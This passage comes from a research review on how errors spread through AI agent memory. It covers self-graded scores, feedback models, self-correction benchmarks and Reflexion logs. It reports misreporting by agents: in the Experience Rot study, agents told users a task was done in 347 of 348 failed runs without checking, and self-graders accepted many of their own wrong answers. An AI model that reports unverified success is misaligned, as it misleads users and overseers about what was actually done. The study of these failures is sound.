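*RoMeRL* (2026) models an agent memory whose entries can change. In this model, if each update corrects a wrong entry with a probability of at least λ, the error lasts at most 1/λ updates on average. If each update also makes a correct entry wrong with a probability of at most γ, it follows that the long-run share of wrong entries is at most γ / (γ + λ). With λ at 20% and γ at 5%, for example, an error lasts at most five updates on average, and at most a fifth of entries are wrong in the long run. A permanent ban sets λ to zero, so nothing limits how long the error lasts.

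### Do agents avoid tools after a chance failure?

*Lessons from Luck* tested one step of this process. Each of its 256 invented settings had a recurring task, two tools and a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50 to 70%. A scripted agent used one of the tools, and the experimenter decided whether the run succeeded. A model then followed ReasoningBank's instructions to write a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run. The new session had the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item.

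After a chance failure of the better tool, the 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson and 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note. After a lucky success of the worse tool, the lesson made almost no difference (0.4% against 0.3%). So the chance failure did more damage than the lucky success, even before the agent could stop collecting evidence. ReasoningBank's prompt for failed attempts may partly explain this, because it asks for a cause and a remedy, which assumes that something was wrong.

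The models behind this average differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading its own lesson from the failure, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 27.7% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Opus wrote that a single failure was expected, since the tool failed in about one in eight runs.

Most of the effect came from settings where the log left it unclear whether one failure made another more likely. The lesson added about 18 percentage points in those settings, compared with 4 where the log included a statement that failures were independent. Using the same instructions for both outcomes, with an explicit option to change nothing, reduced the overall rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 3.1%. These instructions might also make agents slower to notice that a tool has really broken, but the experiment did not test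 this.

The experiment covered only the next choice, so it does not show that the avoidance lasts. In a related experiment, *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, the same author gave agents six inherited notes (Nakayashiki, 2026). One note prohibited a targeted discount because an earlier discount had hurt customer retention, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. Before deciding, the agent could check the source records behind two of the six notes.

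In the main run, with six models, the agents checked the prohibition in 20% of cases. When the same note contained no prohibition, they checked it 67% of the time. They followed the outdated rule in 116 of 150 decisions. But all 32 agents that found the newer record through their own checks followed it, and when the harness made sure that record was included, 145 of 150 did. So these agents kept the false belief because they didn't check it, and they gave it up readily once they saw the newer record.

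In a later experiment, agents also checked the prohibition more often when they had more checks available, 17% of the time with two and 89% with four. With only two, a one-sentence rule to prefer notes that limit an option under consideration was enough to correct most of the decisions.

### Optimistic errors that produce no visible failure

The claim that use corrects over-optimism assumes that the agent notices failures. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose tools changed without warning. In one case, an agent had learned to list the participants of a calendar event in a field named "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests". It still accepted requests that used "attendees", but stored the event without participants.

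Experienced agents succeeded on only 49% of tasks with changes of this kind, even when the tool definition they were given contained the new name, while agents new to the task nearly always succeeded. The experienced agents could have opened the stored event to check it, but in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation they told the user the task was done. If they had saved those reports to memory, each failure would have counted as another success for the old method.

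### How lenient grading gives wrong memories more influence

In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi and colleagues study agents that store each task with their answer and a score for it, usually a self-grade. They measure the main weakness of such scores as leniency, L, the probability that the grader accepts a wrong answer, and use s for the probability that it accepts a correct one. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4-mini 54% and the larger GPT-5.4 41%. The three tests did not all determine the correct answers in the same way, so the rates can't be used to rank the models, but they show that a larger model can still be lenient.

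A memory's influence depends on how often the agent retrieves it and how much it trusts it after retrieval. Inflated scores can raise both.

Take retrieval first, in a harness that favours memories with high scores. Suppose it picks each memory with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, Q is the score and T is a setting that controls how strongly the harness prefers high scores (the lower T, the stronger the preference). The store has R correct memories, all with score 1, and W wrong ones. An accurate grader gives the wrong ones a score of 0, and their share of retrievals is

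W / (W + R·e^(1/T))

If the grader gives them a score of b instead, the share becomes

W·e^(b/T) / (W·e^(b/T) + R·e^(1/T))

The amplification is the second share divided by the first, and it cannot exceed e^(b/T). With 20 wrong memories, 80 correct ones and T = 0.5, the wrong memories make up 3.3% of retrievals when the scores are accurate. If the grader gives every wrong memory a score of 1, their share rises to 20%, about six times as much.

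That sixfold increase is relative to a perfect grader, however. Wrong memories make up 20% of this store, so picking memories at random would also retrieve them 20% of the time. In this example, inflated scores remove the protection that accurate scores would have given, but they don't make a wrong memory more likely to be retrieved than a correct one. The increase is also calculated for a store at one moment, so it does not by itself imply growth over time.

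Many harnesses search by similarity alone, so inflated scores do not change which memories are retrieved. They can still change how much the agent trusts a memory, because the agent sees the score next to it. If τ(Q) is the weight the agent gives a memory with score Q, inflating a wrong memory's score from 0 to b multiplies its influence by τ(b) / τ(0). For example, an agent that follows 60% of memories marked correct and 20% of those marked wrong would give a wrong memory marked correct three times the influence it should have. If a harness uses scores for both retrieval and trust, the two multipliers are multiplied together.

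### When the errors level off and when they run away

To describe growth over time, Asadolahi and colleagues follow the memories that the grader has accepted as correct. Let p be the share of these trusted memories that is actually wrong. The agent's error rate on new tasks is

e = e₀ + kp

Here e stands for the error rate and no longer for the constant. The term e₀ is the error rate when every trusted memory is correct, and k is the amount by which it rises when all of them are wrong. The agent then grades its new answers. A share e of them is wrong, and the grader accepts a fraction L of these. The remaining 1 − e are correct, and it accepts a fraction s. Among the newly accepted answers, the wrong share is therefore

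next p = eL / (eL + (1 − e)s)

An agent with e₀ = 0.3, L = 0.4 and s = 0.9 would have p = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.63) = 16% if memories had no effect on its errors. With k = 0.38, roughly the value Asadolahi and colleagues measured in the database experiment described below, some wrong memories cause new errors, and the grader accepts some of those. Starting from a clean memory, p rises from 16% to 20.1%, then 21.1%, and settles near 21.5%. The agent's error rate settles at about 38% instead of 30%.

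The errors compound, but each round adds less than the one before. Near the level where the error rate settles, one extra percentage point of wrong memories leads to only about 0.27 extra points in the next round. A high error rate also falls towards that level, so a memory that starts 90% wrong drops to 44%, then 28%, then 23%. It recovers because the agent, when grading its answers, accepts a larger share of the correct ones than of the wrong ones, and if the two shares were equal, grading would filter out nothing.

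In general the resting point is stable if

kLs / (e(L − s) + s)² < 1

where e is the error rate at that point. When this number reaches 1, small increases no longer fade. For the agent above, that happens when k reaches about 0.79.

| Effect of wrong memories on errors, k | Where the wrong share ends up (e₀ = 0.3, L = 0.4, s = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 0.38 | 21.5% |
| 0.75 | 40% from a start below 80%; 100% from a start above 80% |
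| 0.80 | 100% from any start |

When k is 0.75, a bad enough start can trap an agent that would otherwise have settled at 40%. Errors can take over completely only if e₀ + k is also at least 1, meaning that the agent fails every task when all its trusted memories are wrong. An agent that can still solve some tasks from its own knowledge or by looking at the environment keeps producing correct answers, which dilute the wrong ones.

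### Why another judge did not repair the memory

One remedy is to have a better model grade the stored answers again. Asadolahi and colleagues tried this on 300 memories written by Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared each judge's errors with Haiku's grading errors and lowered the scores of answers that the judge considered wrong. Before correction, the stored scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with the truth, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

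| Check on the stored answers | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's grading errors | Correlation of its verdicts with the truth | Correlation of the corrected scores with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku itself, as an adversarial judge | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 judges | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
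| Check against retrieved sources | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The smallest judge made fairly independent errors but was no better than guessing, and its corrections made the scores worse. The larger judges had more knowledge but tended to be wrong about the same answers as Haiku. Combining the judges didn't help because averaging cancels errors only when they differ, and the errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. The check that looked up outside information succeeded because it didn't depend on information already in a model.

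If a correct answer and a wrong one both have a score of 1, any adjustment based only on the score will change both equally. Telling them apart requires new evidence about each memory.

Asadolahi and colleagues call their requirement the Error-Independence Assumption: a useful checker must track the truth and must not repeat the agent's own grading errors. Their proof splits the checker's error into a part that is β times the agent's grading error and a part unrelated to it. The correction moves each stored score some way towards the checker's verdict. With the best choice of distance, it removes this fraction of the variance (the spread) of the grading errors:

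(1 − β)²V / ((1 − β)²V + N)

V is the variance of the agent's grading errors, and N is the variance of the checker's unrelated errors. If V is 1 and N is 0.5, a fully independent checker (β = 0) removes 67%, compared with 33% at β = 0.5 and only 7% at β = 0.8. At β = 1 or above, no correction of this kind helps. The name therefore implies a somewhat stricter condition than the mathematics requires, because a checker that shares some of the agent's errors can still be useful.

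The experiment is narrower than the formula. Its questions were very hard for the agent, and only 15 of the 144 answers that Haiku had accepted were correct. A judge may be able to find a bug or an arithmetic mistake by working through an answer, but it can't work out an obscure fact that it doesn't know. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may also know more of the answers. The result is good evidence that extra opinions can't replace missing information, but it doesn't show that stronger judges fail at every kind of task.

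### Text-to-SQL: self-graded memory helped, and correcting it helped more

Asadolahi and colleagues then tested a complete agent on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that the agent answers by writing SQL database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past cases, along with its own grades of correct or incorrect, then wrote a query and graded the result. The benchmark counted an answer as correct if the query returned the same data as a reference query, which the agent never saw.

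They compared this agent with the same agent without memory, and with a corrected version called LUCID. LUCID uses the same memories but withdraws the "correct" label from memories whose queries look suspicious. A query is suspicious if it crashes, takes too long, gives different results when run twice, returns nothing for a question that should have an answer, or searches for a name that does not appear in the question. In the last case, the agent may have copied the name from an old memory.

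| Agent | Accuracy, first task order | Accuracy, second task order | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

With self-graded memory, the agent answered about 25 more of the 1,534 questions correctly than with no memory, even though the grader marked 76% of the agent's wrong answers as correct. Past cases can evidently help even when many of their labels are wrong, perhaps because a faulty query still shows which tables a database contains. Correcting the labels added about 44 more correct answers. The gain was clear in both task orders, but two orders are too few to show how much it varies.

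LUCID missed many wrong memories, but about 90% of the memories it flagged were wrong, compared with 46% of all memories. For this method, flagging accurately matters more than catching every wrong memory. If withdrawing trust from a wrong memory brings an average benefit of g, and withdrawing it from a correct one does an average harm of h, the correction helps overall when the share of flagged memories that are wrong exceeds h / (g + h). That threshold is 50% if the benefit and harm are equal, and 75% if the harm is three times the benefit.

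LUCID used no reference answers but got external feedback from running code, as ACE did when it was run without correct solutions. The shop agent could get the same kind of feedback by counting the payments in its database.

### Testing the feedback model against the data

Asadolahi and colleagues also used the BIRD runs to estimate the feedback model's parameters, obtaining e₀ = 0.32, k = 0.38, L = 0.76 and s = 0.90. With these values, the model predicts that 45% of trusted memories will be wrong, close to the observed 42%. Without feedback, it predicts 28%, and they conclude that the loop made the memory about 1.6 times as corrupt as lenient grading alone would have.

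The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four values came from the same runs as the 42%, and the formula for the wrong share among accepted answers holds for any set of graded answers, whatever caused the errors. The agent got 46% of the questions wrong, and putting e = 0.46 into the formula gives 42% directly.

The contrast with 28% depends on e₀, the error rate on questions where the agent retrieved no wrong memories that it trusted. Those questions may have been easier. The agent with no memory got 47.6% wrong. If it had graded its answers with the same leniency, about 43% of the accepted ones would have been wrong, slightly more than with the feedback loop. So the figures fit the model, but they also fit an agent whose memory caused no net increase in errors.

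The value of k has a similar problem. The agent's error rate rose from 32% when the retrieved memories were clean to 61% when they were all wrong but trusted. Some of this rise may have occurred because similar questions contain similar traps, so an agent that failed the old ones would fail the new one with or without memory. Asadolahi and colleagues checked for this by measuring k separately for simple, moderate and challenging questions, and it stayed between 0.32 and 0.40. But those groups are broad, and two questions about the same confusing database can share a trap at any level of difficulty. LUCID's gain is better evidence that false labels do harm, since only the labels differed between the two agents.

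The model also keeps leniency constant, but a grader that reads the same false memories as the agent may become more lenient as the memory gets worse. If L in the earlier example rose steadily from 0.4 with a clean memory to 0.8 with an entirely wrong one, p would settle at 28% instead of 21.5%. The model also simplifies by treating memories as separate answers, when an agent can recreate a lesson from the behaviour that the lesson caused. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

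The assumption in e = e₀ + kp that e rises linearly with p may matter most. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measured what happens when an agent stores every answer and never deletes anything. The main test started with ten records of one figure for an invented company, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, the harness picked eight records at random, the model used them to answer a question, and the harness added the answer to the store.

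Storing everything means L and s are both 1, so the feedback model reduces to next p = e. If e rose linearly with p, with e₀ = 0.3 and k = 0.38, every run would move towards a wrong share of about 48%. But of 220 runs with five small models, 173 ended with a mostly false store, 39 with a mostly true one and 8 in between. The split also appeared when one, three or five of the ten records were false at the start. Larger models did no better, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs.

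Chen and colleagues trace the split to models copying the records they retrieve. The more false records a model retrieved, the more likely it was to repeat the falsehood, so a store that leaned toward true or false records tended to lean further the same way. When they replaced the model with a simulated one that ignored the records and gave false answers at a fixed rate of 30%, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle.

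An invented fact is close to the worst case because the agent has no other source for it. When all eight records contained the same falsehood about a real subject, agents repeated it 71% of the time if they knew the subject poorly and 41% if they knew it well. The SQL agent was in an even better position because it could work out a query from the database itself. Still, an average such as BIRD's 42% could hide a similar split, with nearly all the memories correct for some databases and nearly all wrong for others.

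The results also depended on how the harness chose records. Choosing them by similarity instead of at random cut the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points when 10% of the records were false at the start, but raised it by 7 points when 90% were. A rule that stored an answer only if repeated attempts agreed on it made every model's store about 99% false. Once most of the records were false, the attempts agreed on the false answer, and the rule rejected the occasional correct one.

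Chen and colleagues found that early corrections worked best. They gave some runs a fixed number of answers that were certain to be true. Without these answers, 47% of runs ended mostly false. The share fell to 40% when the answers came at the end, 33% when they were spread evenly, and 20% when they came at the start. The store is small early in a run, so each true record makes up a larger part of it, and the models are more likely to retrieve that record before they have added many copies of the falsehood.

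## Tests of whether agents can diagnose their own mistakes

To learn from a failure, an agent has to notice it, find the step that went wrong and explain the mistake correctly. In most early tests of these abilities, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer and could change it, all within a single session. Later tests follow agents that retry a task and carry a written diagnosis into each new attempt, so a wrong diagnosis can harm later attempts.

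### Reviewing an answer without outside help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as they matched. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions) and HotPotQA.

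| Accuracy in % | First answer | After two rounds, model decides | With correct answers as a stop signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

The stop signal keeps every correct answer and gives the model another guess after every wrong one, so accuracy cannot fall. Without it, GPT-3.5 changed so many correct answers on CommonSenseQA that its accuracy nearly halved. The wrong options in that test look plausible, and a request to find problems can push a model towards one of them. GPT-4 lost much less, and its samples were small, so its two-point fall on CommonSenseQA represents only four questions out of 200. The HotPotQA row is directly relevant to Reflexion, whose reported gain on that test also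 relied on access to the correct answers.

A review also takes extra model calls, which could be used in other ways. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers to GSM8K over two rounds reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over the same number of separate answers reached 88.2%.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models grade and revise their own work for ten rounds, keeping a revision only if its grade went up. In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to be diabetic as saying that healthy rats had developed diabetes. A human rater gave the translation −11 on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. Two revisions later, the sentence began with "Presently" instead of "At this point", but the meaning was still reversed. The human score was still −11, while GPT-4's own score had risen from −11 to 0.

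Across 50 such translations, GPT-4 overrated its work by 8.1 points before revising and by 14.6 after ten rounds, though quality did not measurably improve. The procedure probably caused part of this increase. If a grader makes random errors, a system that keeps only revisions with higher grades will tend to keep those the grader overrated. An agent that stores only the lessons it rates highly would run the same risk. Xu, Zhu and colleagues found that larger models and accurate external feedback reduced the bias.

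*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts that are easy to check one by one. Self-correction worked with reliable external feedback or fine-tuning on large amounts of data. The review identified producing feedback as the bottleneck, since models could often use good feedback when they had it. The full title of *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) states a similar result, that models can correct reasoning errors once they are given the location.

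### What has changed with newer models

Some models can now correct their own mistakes, contrary to the general claim that they cannot. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, with no outside feedback. One task was to find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task rose from 75.6% to 93.6% after it reviewed its answers once, and it did not change any correct answers to wrong ones.

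The gain disappeared where checking was harder. On multiple-choice questions from a difficult reasoning benchmark, Haiku corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Across that benchmark's subtasks, reviews helped more on those whose answers two other models had rated easier to verify (correlation 0.65).

Even a clear gain may not reflect better judgement. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek V3.1's score rose from 13.5% to 20%, but it changed 63% of its initially correct answers. Its first score was so low that switching answers almost at random might also have raised it.

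Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that explains much of this variation. If A is the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that a review corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A)r − Ah

Two Llama models show how much starting accuracy matters. Both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The small model started at 17% on GSM8K and gained 25.5 percentage points, even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. The large model started at 89% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and lost 1.1 points, even though it changed only 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time gains from a review only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than nine times the share of right answers it makes wrong.

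When 29 open-weight models, some trained for reasoning, reviewed their answers, accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Prompts and settings differed between models, so these counts cannot be used to rank them.

Models sometimes fail to correct an error even when they have the knowledge to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which the success rate drops when the mistake is the model's own. For example, a model that fixes 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%, about the average for the 14 models tested without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui attributes the problem to training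 examples, which rarely show a writer stopping to correct an error.

Those errors were planted, however. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had actually made as the user's, the models caught only 4 to 11% of them. Many of the mistakes they missed may come from gaps in their knowledge, which internal feedback cannot fill, as *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, often produce words like "Wait". *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight such models. After a model had reached its first answer, over 90% of its further reflections confirmed that answer, and usually less than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. These reflections raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The analysis leaves out mistakes that a model fixed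 before it reached any answer, and many of the confirmed answers were correct. Still, the results give little reason to treat a reasoning model's reflection on its own answer as an independent check. Training models to judge their own solutions may help more. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models did this much more accurately after such training.

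Knowing that an answer is wrong does not guarantee a good diagnosis either. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write new trick questions of a kind used in psychology, without copying published ones. Three of the eight also judged all the questions, including their own. Each model then learned which of its questions had failed, explained why and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed second attempts broke the same kind of rule as before. A few kinds of failure were so common that 75% would be expected by chance, so the tendency to repeat a mistake was real but modest. A plain retry worked about as well as two of the three forms of written reflection. Five reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained 22 percentage points on average, the same as the other three.

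A better diagnosis can help a model fix many more of its mistakes. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Olausson and colleagues in which GPT-4's success rate at repairing programs was 33.3% with its own feedback and 52.6% with a person's.

### "Honest Lying": false diagnoses that repeat

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined public logs of Reflexion runs, in which GPT-3.5 attempted each of 134 ALFWorld chores up to 15 times, with its own critiques in context on every retry. They describe a failure they call memory confabulation, in which an agent stores a false account of its task and keeps acting on it, even though the environment states the correct task at the start of every attempt.

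They detect it with the Reflection Repetition Rate:

repetition rate = near-copies of an earlier reflection / all reflections after the first

A reflection is a near-copy if its text is at least 0.85 similar to an earlier one on a scale from 0 to 1. The near-copy rate is the share of reflections after the first that are near-copies, so if an agent writes 14 reflections and 10 of the last 13 are near-copies, the rate is 77%. Dixit and colleagues call an environment (one chore in one simulated house) "frozen" if the rate is 50% or more.

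The agent failed at least once in 50 of the 134 environments, and 16 of those 50 were frozen. The frozen ones took an average of 7.6 trials to solve, compared with 1.5 for the others. The agent wrote 121 reflections in the frozen environments, and none named the object the chore was about. In one environment, the task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

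Dixit and colleagues blame pass/fail feedback, from which the agent learns that it failed but not where. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, 56% of the reflections in frozen cases described only the symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, but not which requirement the item failed to meet. In HumanEval, by contrast, a failing unit test shows which check the program did not pass.

| Domain | Feedback | Frozen cases | What "frozen" meant |
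|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Pass/fail | 16 of 50 (32%) | At least half of later reflections were near-copies |
| WebShop | Pass/fail | 55 of 67 (82%) | The same |
| HotPotQA | Right/wrong | 46 of 100 (46%) | The agent never answered correctly in seven trials |
| HumanEval | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) | At least half of later reflections were near-copies |

The average "repetition rate" of 0.059 in the HotPotQA row is the share of wrong answers that the agent corrected from one trial to the next. The figures for ALFWorld (0.64) and WebShop (0.83) measure repeated text, so a high value is bad for them and good for HotPotQA. The paper compares all three as if they were correction rates.

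The three remaining domains weakly support the idea that detailed feedback helps. Three more frozen problems in HumanEval would have brought its share to 30%, close to ALFWorld's. The domains also differ in much besides feedback, including length and difficulty. And Reflexion's agent wrote its own tests for programming tasks, so the more detailed feedback there wasn't fully independent of the agent.

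### Did the false memories cause the failures?

To find out, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 frozen environments, emptying the agent's memory before every trial, and then tried two repairs. One asked the agent to fill in a form with the failed step, the cause and a new plan. The other used a program to search the log for actions that the agent kept repeating or for which the environment had returned "Nothing happens". The program added these failures to the reflection prompt, so the agent no longer had to find them. Each run allowed about ten trials.

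| Run | Environments solved | Reflections naming the right object | Average repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, memory wiped | 2 of 16 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, reflection form | 2 of 16 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, failures extracted by program | 3 of 16 | 86% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary Reflexion | 2 of 16 | 100% | 0.53 |

With its memory wiped, the agent solved two environments in one trial each, instead of seven and eight. Dixit and colleagues conclude that memory had hurt its performance in those two. They class the other 14 as too hard for the agent with or without memory.

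The paper's own figures contradict that classification. It reports that none of the 16 environments were solved originally, but it also lists how many trials each one took to solve, from 2 to 14. These numbers average 7.6, which the paper gives as the average time to a solution. By this list, the agent solved 10 of the 14 "too hard" environments within ten trials with memory, and none of them without it. Read literally, the comparison shows that memory helped in ten cases and hurt in two.

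That reading would also be too confident, because the comparison had only one run per condition and the model that OpenAI served as GPT-3.5 may have changed since the original logs. Chance alone can produce large gaps between single runs. If an agent has a 20% chance of success on every attempt, whatever is in its memory, one run in five will succeed on the first attempt and about one in four will still be failing after six.

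It is hard to see how an agent whose notes always named the wrong object could have finished these chores. The agent may have ignored the notes and followed the task statement, or the analysis may be mistaken. Dixit and colleagues took the target object from the name of each environment's folder. If some folders were matched with the wrong logs, correct reflections would be counted as wrong. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but comparing the folder names with the task statements inside the logs would settle it. It would also help to know how often reflections named the right object in the 34 environments that were not frozen, which the paper does not report.

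A high repetition rate can be a result of repeated failure rather than a cause. Dixit and colleagues take the rate's 0.81 correlation with the number of trials needed as a sign that frozen memory predicts failure. But a longer series of failures produces more reflections, and each new one has more earlier ones to resemble. If any two reflections have a 20% chance of being near-copies, the expected repetition rate is 20% after two reflections and 71% after fourteen, even though the agent's tendency to repeat itself has not changed. The rate also doesn't distinguish a correct lesson, repeated because the agent still needs it, from a false one.

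The program that extracts failures clearly changed what the agent wrote, though some of that change was almost guaranteed because the new prompt restated the task and told the agent to name exact objects. With the program, the agent solved one more environment than in the run with no memory, and the original agent had eventually solved that one too. The agent still solved two of the four frozen HumanEval problems. The average repetition rate on those four fell from 0.59 to 0.44 only because the agent solved two problems on its first try, before it had written any reflections. The rate rose on the other two.

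GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections, so it no longer showed GPT-3.5's confusion about the task. It still repeated itself often and solved no more tasks than GPT-3.5 did without memory, so misnaming the object evidently doesn't fully explain the failures. It also sometimes copied its numbered plan into the game as if it were a command. Both models are far behind current ones, which may no longer confuse a mug with a tomato.

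### BenchTrace: scoring the diagnosis separately

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores an agent's diagnosis of its mistakes separately from its later performance. It contains 1,821 recorded episodes from six kinds of task, including text adventures, household chores and travel planning. Two AI annotators marked the main failures in each episode, and a human expert settled their disagreements.

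A model reads an episode and answers three questions: whether the agent could have done better, which steps went wrong, and what the mistake was. Before the third question, the model receives the correct answer to the second, so an error in finding the steps does not affect its explanation. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each answered all three questions correctly for fewer than 30% of episodes.

Both models noticed about 94% of failures, but this is weak evidence that they can detect failures. Every episode in the collection contains one, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The text-adventure prompt, for example, also states the agent's score and the maximum. Only travel planning, where the errors are subtle, was a real test, and the models noticed 60 to 66% of failures there.

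Huang, Cheng and colleagues identify diagnosis as the main bottleneck, because wrong explanations made up the largest share of the errors. But the main bottleneck depends on the kind of failure. In a separate analysis of mistakes that usually involve a single step, the models noticed a failure in 3,302 cases, found the right place in only 745 of them, and correctly explained 363 of those 745. Under the strict scoring used here, a model that names two steps fails even if one of them is correct.

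These scores may even overstate how well agents diagnose their own mistakes. The episodes came from several models and agent designs, so the tested models were mostly judging other agents' work, and Tsui's results suggest that models more readily catch errors that aren't their own.

The second half of the benchmark tests whether a diagnosis helps later. An agent first learns from an episode containing a failure, then from up to nine unrelated episodes. The harness then places the agent in a new episode, just before the point where a similar failure occurred, and records whether the agent avoids that failure. Every agent design learns from the same episodes, which removes the differences that arise when each agent collects its own experience.

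With Qwen3-32B, most memory designs helped the agent avoid more failures than it did without memory. But with the stronger GPT-4.1, the agent with memory avoided the target failure less often than the agent without it in 8 of 12 combinations of memory design and task, even though its overall score was higher in 11 of the 12. Memory evidently helped in ways other than preventing the target failure.

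Agents avoided the failure in 48.5% of cases where the model had answered all three questions correctly, compared with 37.3% of the rest. Finding the right steps did not help by itself. The published figures imply that agents avoided the failure in only about 21% of cases where the model found the right steps but explained the mistake wrongly, compared with about 40% where it identified the wrong steps altogether.

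A half-right diagnosis may therefore be worse than a completely wrong one, perhaps because the agent returns to the right moment with bad advice. The mix of tasks could also explain the gap. In household chores, for example, models were fairly good at finding the failed steps, but agents rarely avoided the failures. The three questions also test what the model can say about an episode, which may differ from the lesson that the memory design stored.

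Lessons could also be accurate but too narrow. In a detective game, one agent noted that the restaurant to the north was a deadly trap. Another wrote that it should avoid areas that had led to death, which also applies in other games. When the lesson came from a different text adventure, all six memory designs scored below the agent without memory, although most avoided the target failure more often. One design avoided it in 46% of cases, against 27% without memory, but scored 17.6 against 23.9. An agent that avoids a mistake can evidently give up useful actions too, much like one that bans a working tool.

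Huang, Cheng and colleagues also report that agents forget early lessons as unrelated episodes accumulate. In text adventures, Reflexion avoided a failure 27% of the time right after the lesson and 17% of the time with nine other episodes in between. But the agent without memory, which had no lesson to forget, also fell, from 23% to 8%. The later tests were probably harder, or the difference was due to chance, since the percentages suggest only about a dozen cases per design.

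### What a log can show about cause

A log can show that an agent stored a false statement, that the statement was in its context on the next attempt, and that its actions were consistent with the statement. That would be useful in the mug task, because someone could delete the notes about the tomato. But the log can't show how the agent would have acted without those notes. Hard tasks lead to many failures and therefore many reflections, so the agent may write about a tomato because it is already failing for some other reason.

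To test whether the notes caused the failures, one could restart the mug task from the fifth trial and run it twenty times each with the original notes, no notes, an irrelevant note of the same length, and the original notes with "tomato" corrected to "mug". If the agent succeeds more often without the original notes than with them, the notes caused some of the failures. The runs with the irrelevant note would show whether any extra text does the same harm, and the runs with the corrected notes would show whether naming the wrong object caused it.

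Even this would test only whether the note changes behaviour. For the error to reinforce itself, that behaviour must also produce another false note. To test this, the agent could write its next reflection after each of these attempts with the old notes hidden. If the tomato still appears, the agent's behaviour brought it back. If it appears only when the old notes are visible, the agent is probably copying its own text, and a harness could stop that by leaving earlier reflections out of the prompt.

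## Experiments on rewriting memory again and again

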